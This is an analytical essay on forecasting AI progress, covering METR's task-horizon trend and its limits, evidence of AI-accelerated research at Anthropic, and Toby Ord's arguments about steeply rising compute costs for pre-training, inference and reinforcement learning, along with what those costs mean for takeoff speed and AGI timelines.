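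Some parts of the graph are based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that most of 2025's progress was in the range of one to four hours, which has only 14 tasks. Since the topics are public, a company could train its models on similar problems, even by accident. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth is also based on six years of earlier data and similar trends in other tests.

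### Work that nobody can score automatically

METR's November update also included AI research tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

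These results count against a "hot take" Barnes had offered Wiblin, that models might turn out to be relatively good at coming up with research ideas. She reasoned that so many ideas apply a known method to a new problem, and models have been trained on nearly every paper. In one METR task, models were much better than people at guessing roughly which settings would work best for a larger training run. But Barnes also gave the counterargument that ideas are harder to check than code, and so far the results seem to fit that argument better.

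Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Much of that gap could be because contractors take longer than experienced employees, a difference METR had already put at 5 to 18 times. That doesn't explain as easily why OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.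 Four months at one company isn't much data, but a lasting difference would mean that the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's.

Yet AI does seem to be speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. This estimate is based partly on a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

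Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Barnes's two years end in February 2027. Her marker for the start of self-improvement was models supplying 90% of the research effort. A doubling of the pace doesn't show that they have reached that share.

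## Ord: each further gain costs far more compute

METR's graph shows AI progress over time. That progress looks much less impressive when Toby Ord plots it against cost. AI can get better every year even if each improvement costs far more than the last, as long as companies keep multiplying their spending. Ord wanted to know how long they could continue doing so, and what would happen to the price of AI if they had to pay for improvements in a different way.

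### Reliable scaling, poor returns

The case for building ever larger models began with "scaling laws", which OpenAI researchers published in 2020. They trained models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of text it hadn't seen. As compute increased, the error fell along a smooth curve that held over many orders of magnitude. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Ord, stresses how shallow that curve is:

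error is proportional to compute^(−0.05)

| Compute multiplied by | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 70 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

Halving the error takes a million times as much compute, and halving it again takes another million times as much. Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that anyone asked beforehand what they hoped for would have named a much smaller number. Text also runs short, and according to the same 2020 results, halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much of it.

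Ord accepts that the error score may be a bad measure of what matters. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By this law, each increase removed only 19% of the error, yet users noticed a huge difference both times. The score is also a harsh measure, because no reader could predict every next word of an unfamiliar text, so some error will remain however good the model gets. The law is good evidence that progress takes a lot of compute, but it can't be used to predict when abilities will level off.

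Companies went ahead because they could spend much more. Ord said academics would have ruled out an experiment bigger than any their field had run, while a company could raise the money for it. His essay cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that combined rate, halving the error takes about five and a half years. If companies stopped adding compute and relied on algorithms, it would take more than twelve. Ord thinks better algorithms haven't changed the exponent, so the next halving still takes a million times as much compute as the last.

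Whether companies can keep adding compute depends on what customers will pay. Suppose ten times the compute brings in only five times the revenue. After three steps, costs have grown 1,000-fold and revenue 125-fold. If each step instead brings in more than ten times the revenue, the revenue from each model can fund the next, even if scaling looks poor on a technical measure.

Ord also thought that pre-training had stopped delivering even these returns after GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute, and press reports in late 2024 described disappointment inside the company and similar trouble at its rivals. OpenAI launched the model quietly, said it wasn't a frontier model and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord called this account "somewhat disputed", because some people found GPT-4.5 very impressive. Users should also have expected a smaller jump even if nothing had gone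 wrong, because a tenfold increase is only a little over half of the earlier 70-fold steps between generations on a logarithmic scale.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the gains from pre-training have since resumed, because companies say little about how they divide compute between the stages of training. METR's trend has sped up since GPT-4.5, so any weakness in pre-training hasn't slowed overall progress. Ord still saw a limit in July 2026, because companies had already trained on nearly every book and scientific paper, and another year's worth would add little.

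### Charts that hide the cost

Companies usually present their results on charts with a logarithmic cost axis, where each step to the right means ten times as much compute. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems at $1 per problem, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. The three results form a straight line on such a chart, which looks like steady progress, but going from 20% to 50% costs an extra $9 per problem, while going from 50% to 80% costs an extra $90.

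People are used to logarithmic charts from Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the power of computer chips. The logarithmic vertical axis in those charts makes the progress look smaller than it was. The AI charts instead understate the rise in cost.

Ord's example was a preview of OpenAI's o3, which scored about 80% on a set of visual puzzles but used roughly 1,000 times as much compute as the earlier o1, which had scored about 20%. Wiblin, summarising Ord's analysis, said the results were consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve one of the puzzles in a couple of minutes, and Ord thought an online worker would do it for less than $5. To solve the same puzzle, o3 made 1,024 separate attempts, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the most common answer. Together, the attempts contained as much text as the entire *Encyclopaedia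 Britannica*.

Ord thought this had cost tens of thousands of dollars per puzzle, while 80,000 Hours (2025) puts it at more than $1,000 in the episode's notes. Even the lower figure is 200 times what the online worker would charge. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers scored about 50%. The preview had been trained on similar puzzles, and Ord couldn't tell how much of the difference came from that training and how much from the extra compute.

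He suspected that the companies had been confused by their own charts, and didn't think they were usually trying to deceive anyone. The o3 result was also useful because it showed what might be affordable a year or more later. But judging whether a new model is better requires comparing it with the old one at the same cost.

### Paying at every use

The o3 result is an example of inference scaling, which means using more compute each time a model is run to get better answers. Pre-training mostly requires compute only once, though a larger model also needs somewhat more compute to run.

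Ord's rule of thumb was that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training compute with extra inference makes every use ten times more expensive. Suppose transformative AI needs a model two GPT generations beyond GPT-4, and each generation represents a 100-fold increase in compute. If pre-training has stalled and inference has to replace both increases, each use takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much compute. A system that people expected to cost $1 an hour would then cost $10,000 an hour.

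In a later essay, Ord cited a rate that looks worse, in which matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. The two rates agree if a model with 100 times the training compute is about ten times larger and so already needs ten times as much compute to run.

This matters a lot for takeoff speed. If each copy needs 10,000 times as much compute, the chips that Davidson expected to run 100 million copies of AGI can run only 10,000. Ord expected such a system to spread gradually as its price fell from $10,000 an hour to $5,000 and then $2,000, with new groups of customers adopting it at each price. At first it might be worth paying for only in special cases, such as a six-hour demonstration at the United Nations, which he suggested would be worthwhile even at $1 million an hour.

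How fast would the price fall? Wiblin guessed at nearly tenfold a year, which would bring $10,000 down to $10 in about three years. The delay is quite sensitive to that guess:

| Yearly fall in price | Price after three years | Time to reach $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $10 | 3 years |
| Fourfold | $156 | 5 years |
| Twofold | $1,250 | 10 years |

Ord replied that costs will eventually stop falling, and nobody knows at what level. If they stopped after two tenfold drops, the system would still cost $100 an hour, too much for most jobs. Wiblin pointed out that human brains use far less energy, so there should be plenty of room for improvement. Ord agreed, but thought it might take a breakthrough rather than more refinement of today's methods.

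In his own later figures, o1 needed about three times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as o3 to get the same score, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. Together, these amount to about a ninefold fall in less than a year. If the price of each token stayed the same, the fall in the cost of getting a given score would match Wiblin's guess. However, these comparisons are on different tests and don't show how prices moved in 2026.

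A high price also matters less when someone needs an answer only once. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a response on LessWrong, accepted that high costs would probably limit widespread use, but suggested that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't. In July 2026 Anthropic described a similar case in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and experts had missed it during two years of review. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, or roughly $1,700 an hour.

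Few companies would pay that for routine office work. But once someone has found an attack, a proof or a better training algorithm, everyone else can use it without paying to find it again. For discoveries like these, inference is a one-off expense, much like pre-training. Ord's argument is therefore weakest for AI research, where Davidson and Kokotajlo expect automation to matter most.

Ord also predicted that some people would get access to the strongest AI abilities well before others. For a while, anyone could use the best AI system for $20 a month. Then OpenAI introduced a subscription at ten times the price, and Ord expected more such tiers. Whether these tiers are worthwhile depends on how many customers move up. If a fifth of them will pay ten times as much, the higher tier brings in twice the revenue of the lower one, but if only a twentieth will, it brings in half.

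Ord worried most about what companies might do privately, such as using a million times the usual compute on important internal work. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Ord expected this gap, but the main reason Axios gives for it is that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely.

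### The end of cheap reinforcement learning

Companies can also use more compute by doing more reinforcement learning during training. Like the cost of pre-training, the cost of this doesn't go up with the number of users. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord worked out how much it improves performance, using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models.

On a test of competition mathematics, using 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart was consistent with this estimate, showing scores rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Matching the gain from one full GPT generation would take roughly a million times as much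 reinforcement learning compute.

These poor returns were still a bargain at first, because companies started with so little of it:

| Reinforcement learning, compared with pre-training | Total training compute, compared with pre-training | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01x | |
| 10% | 1.1x | 1.09x |
| 100% | 2x | 1.8x |
| 1,000% | 11x | 5.5x |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above. The first two increases are fairly cheap, but the third multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row, and Ord thought the other leading companies weren't far behind. Another million-fold increase would require five new data centres for every chip in xAI's existing data centre, and five years of the world's electricity.

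That would leave inference as the main way to turn more compute into better results. In posts about the first reasoning models, Ord (2025) estimated that longer reasoning already accounted for most of the gains on the benchmarks he examined (82%, 63% and 92%). Reinforcement learning had made the longer reasoning possible, but contributed much less when answers stayed the same length.

The evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from one company's charts, some with no numbers on the cost axis, and the longest comparison uses a single kind of mathematics test. It also covers the reinforcement learning methods of 2024 and 2025, which researchers may have improved since.

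Ord concluded that the poor scaling "lengthens timelines". In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), from February, he expected the "tail-wind" that had driven much of AI progress since 2020 to halve in strength. A reader, Ben West, asked whether the argument implied that it would keep halving with each new generation. So far, though, the slowdown Ord expected hasn't appeared, and the length of tasks AI can complete has been growing faster. METR's graph doesn't show the compute needed for each gain, so it may still have risen as steeply as Ord said, but companies have been able to pay for it or have found cheaper methods.

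In 2025 Ord gave perhaps a one in four chance of AGI by 2030, and he never predicted that AI would stall. He also described a way around the large amount of compute that inference can need. DeepMind had used it to train AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. A neural network searched through possible continuations, using perhaps thousands of times more compute than a quick guess at the best move. DeepMind then trained the network to guess straight away what the long search would have found. The improved network could search better, and this cycle repeated for what Ord thought was more than 1,000 rounds, until the network was far beyond any human player.

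If the same trick worked for general reasoning, a company could pay for the long reasoning during training and sell a model that answered quickly and cheaply. Ord gave the exact method about a 10% chance of working, but thought there was a substantial chance that something like it would. The trick is harder to apply outside games like Go, where a program can always tell who won, because a model writing a letter to persuade a regulator has no such signal and can't send 10,000 versions to find out which works best.

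### Why automated coding may not bring an explosion

Ord returned to the show for *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, which was mainly about self-improvement. Wiblin asked whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Ord said no, then explained that he thought an explosion was unlikely but credible.

His main reason was that AI research involves much more than programming and running simple experiments. He said that even if AI made programming instantaneous, it might not change timelines very much. The harder part is working out what to program when nobody knows which change to a model's basic design would fix a long-standing weakness. His examples of really original ideas in the field included connectionism, which meant building intelligence from networks of simple connected units instead of rules of logic, and the idea that understanding something amounts to being able to compress it.

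Ord thought ideas of that size might come along about once a decade. If AI needs another one, faster coding won't remove the bottleneck. But if small adjustments and more compute are enough, he thought self-improvement might well be quite likely to work.

The recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR thinks AI probably caused in large part, is evidence against the idea that automating the easier work changes little. But it doesn't show that small adjustments will be enough, since they could speed up progress for a while and then run out. The attack on HAWK doesn't show this either, because people had already chosen the target, and checking an attack is much easier than judging a new research direction. METR's finding that models couldn't design useful new tests of AI fits Ord's view better.

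Ord also suspected that researchers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Someone who gives AI a four-hour task saves four hours but doesn't learn what they would have learned by doing it. Many scientists have had their best ideas on a walk or after a night's sleep, and AI doesn't give anyone more of those. This is speculative, and it would matter less once AI systems were having the ideas themselves.

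The rising difficulty of each improvement could prevent an intelligence explosion even if AI could replace every researcher, and Ord didn't think theory could settle whether it would. Growth can be exponential whether it doubles every week or every decade. Ord described Davidson's best guess as about five years of progress in a single year, followed by a plateau. He thought this would be very disruptive, but that the danger would depend on where progress stopped.

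If self-improvement doesn't take off, Ord expects the growth of compute to slow around 2030. Compute has grown so quickly partly because companies have persuaded investors to spend more, and partly because the chipmaker TSMC has shifted production from phone chips to AI chips. Once most of TSMC's production is for AI, further growth will depend on building new factories, which takes much longer.

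Ord said that even after an intelligence explosion, AI would need time to gain experience on the job. A superintelligence trained inside a data centre might be like the brightest graduate in the world, able to learn any job but too inexperienced to be made chief executive of Apple. He guessed that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learned, but they would still have to wait for events that happen only once a decade.

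Wiblin found it hard to believe that AGI could take until 2040, by which time companies might have 10,000 times as much compute. He also listed ways it could come much sooner. AI might improve itself through a brute-force search over experiments, without any great insight. Skills learned on tidy, checkable problems might carry over to messy ones. Companies could also pay many people to grade work that no computer can score, which by some estimates would only double the cost of a training run. Ord agreed with all of this and said he was also very worried about short timelines.

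His forecast is correspondingly wide. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% chance that it would take between three and 100 years. In July he gave it about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. He also thought there was at least a 10% chance that a treaty or other deliberate choice would delay it past 2040. He includes that possibility because he is forecasting when transformative AI will exist, which could be much later than when companies could first have built it.
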